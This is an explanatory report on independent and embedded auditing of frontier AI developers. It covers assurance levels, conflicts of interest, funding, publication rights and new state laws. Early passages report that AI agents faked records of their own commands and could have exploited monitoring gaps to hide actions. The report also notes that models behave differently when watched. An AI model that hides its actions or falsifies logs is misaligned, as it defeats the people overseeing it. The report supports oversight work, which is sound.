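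Evaluators also need to check the logs. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, separately from their pilot, and estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to compare documents with direct tests and with what staff tell them.

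Training records matter because a finished model may not show how it was trained. Anthropic, for example, has reported that a configuration error made rewards depend partly on a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. An outside evaluator who found nothing suspicious in that reasoning would want to know about the error but could not learn of it from the weights.

A company could build outsiders a digital twin of the whole workplace, reproducing some of its internal systems. Charnock and colleagues doubt that this would be easier. The company would have to update the replica whenever it gave an agent a new tool or changed a permission, and outsiders would struggle to verify that it had done so.

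### How long evaluators should stay

Findings about internal systems go out of date quickly. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. They assessed the system as of 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI later said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

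Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every three months. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Where a continuous presence isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular visits, with extra ones after serious incidents. They also discuss unannounced visits, which give a company less time to prepare but are harder to organise around security checks.

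The work takes time and money. The Hugging Face investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that the agents had posted on a shared board. The on-site work was planned for two days but took six, and the AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 in API credits.

People may also behave differently when an evaluator is watching, as models do. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff could censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Longer placements may help, because it is harder to keep up an act for a year than for a week, but they also give evaluators more time to become friends with the people they assess.

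### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far other people can rely on an audit's conclusion. These levels are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can reach.

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit that mainly covers particular systems. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI.
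- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. Auditors look at risks across the whole company, including how it uses models internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, so that auditors take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible.
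- **AAL-4** is continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

The evidence can include model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates computing power, and auditors examine it in more depth at higher levels. If a company claims to monitor every training run, for example, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's list of runs and test the monitor on a few of them. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the list with internal logs and ask engineers about gaps.

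To rule out deception, an auditor would have to show that no run was missing from the list. She could start from the hardware. If the company has 100,000 chips and the listed runs account for 92,000, she has to find out what the other 8,000 are doing. But she also has to verify that the company has only 100,000 chips and that their usage records are genuine, which helps explain why AAL-4 is still a research goal.

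METR's October arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, but six people working on laptops can't rule out deception by a company that controls the systems they use.

### When access depends on the company

The evaluator with the most access to a company's systems may also have the most to lose by offending the company. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the infrastructure it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to models. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects and three international testing exercises they studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had partial independence at most.

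They count evaluators as controlling infrastructure only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will. By that standard, METR has considerable authority over its methods and conclusions at Anthropic but little over the infrastructure. Anthropic supplies the models, systems and office space under a voluntary commitment.

METR's funding is less of a problem. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists its supporters as individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. But METR uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power. According to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial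 relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees.

Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluations, and the two companies already had a partnership to sell AI to businesses. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that the partnership included plans to train 30,000 people on Claude, and that Accenture expected its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double within a year. A finding that damaged Claude's reputation could therefore reduce Accenture's sales.

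Even evaluators without commercial ties have little bargaining power. KPBS reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, although 20 are often necessary by the evaluators' own standard. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

Access and independence also conflict outside the AI labs. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the driverless-car company Waymo as an example. Public crash reports don't show how many miles each company's cars have driven, so the reports alone aren't enough to compare crash rates. A study with access to data on 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driving could make a much better comparison with human drivers, but it depended on Waymo, the company whose safety was in question.

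AI incident reports have the same weakness. Suppose one lab reports 80 incidents in 10 million agent runs and another reports 20 in 1 million. The second lab has fewer incidents but a rate two and a half times as high. An embedded evaluator can find out the number of runs and check whether both labs count incidents the same way. Lin and colleagues think such evidence can have value even when a company is involved in producing it, but they want the company to disclose its definitions and methods and, where feasible, let others replicate the analysis.

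### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

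The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Whoever is right, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, and written rules on what they may share would help. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly deals with publication. Under it, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation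 rule protects OpenAI from rumours but makes an employee's account hard to use when no document supports it.

### Funding, accreditation and the right to publish

One remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

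Koivula and Tlaie estimated contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year. A company contributing 0.05% of its annual capital spending would have to spend $400 billion a year to reach that amount, so a fund paying for embedded teams on this scale would need a higher rate.

A company could still refuse access to an assessor chosen by a pooled fund. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for auditors, and a body that audits them and can revoke their accreditation. This would make it harder for a company to find a lenient evaluator, especially if the law required it to use an accredited one. In a public letter, more than 100 AI researchers set a simpler minimum: evaluators should not belong to AI companies, accept payment that depends on the findings or do other significant business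 with the companies, a condition Accenture would have trouble meeting.

Publication rights have been the hardest to negotiate. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, after both had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. On 15 October, Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without approval.

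Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. They also discuss exit clauses, which let a company block publication as long as the public learns that an assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but readers would then see mostly favourable reports. A blocked report would still be a warning sign if the public knew about the clause.

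### Independent audits in Illinois

A company can end voluntary access at any time, so legal requirements matter. SB 315, the Illinois law that requires audits from 2028, is the first state law to require them every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Charnock and colleagues quote the central provision, which requires a developer to hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". It does not specify what access to models the auditor must have. One of the requirements is to publish a safety framework that describes how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor checking whether a company follows its framework might need logs and interviews more than the model, but would need the model to check a claim about what it can do. The EU's voluntary code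 is more specific about access.

California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal AI use, normally every three months. Embedded evaluators could check the evidence behind those summaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to end the arrangement after a bad report.

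### Combining embedded staff with a maintained copy

Embedded staff and an outside copy of the model could make up for each other's weaknesses. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could read the agents' transcripts but could not query the model involved. With a preserved copy, they could have replayed the attack from different points and changed one detail at a time, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5. The UK institute, by contrast, could run Mythos 5 but did not know how Anthropic had trained it.

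A combined arrangement could work like this:

1. When the company updates its product, an embedded evaluator compares the fingerprints of the weights, filters and system prompt in use with those of the copy.
2. She tells an outside team whether they match, without revealing anything else about the model.
3. The outside team runs its secret tests on the copy, which could sit in an enclave like the one in the Gemini pilot.
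4. If the team finds a failure, the embedded evaluator searches the company's internal logs for similar behaviour.

Matching fingerprints would give the outside team evidence that the copy was current. The check would also fit Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audit findings should lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. If the fingerprints stopped matching, the result would lapse until someone repeated the test.

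The outside team would also depend less on the company's goodwill if it had a contractual right to keep using the copy on hardware the company didn't control. The company could then stop sending updates but could not immediately end all testing.

None of the autumn agreements, as announced, provides for such a copy. Anthropic's terms would also need an exception, because METR's embedded team cannot currently share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The exception could be narrow, since the outside team only needs to know the date, the version and whether the fingerprints match.
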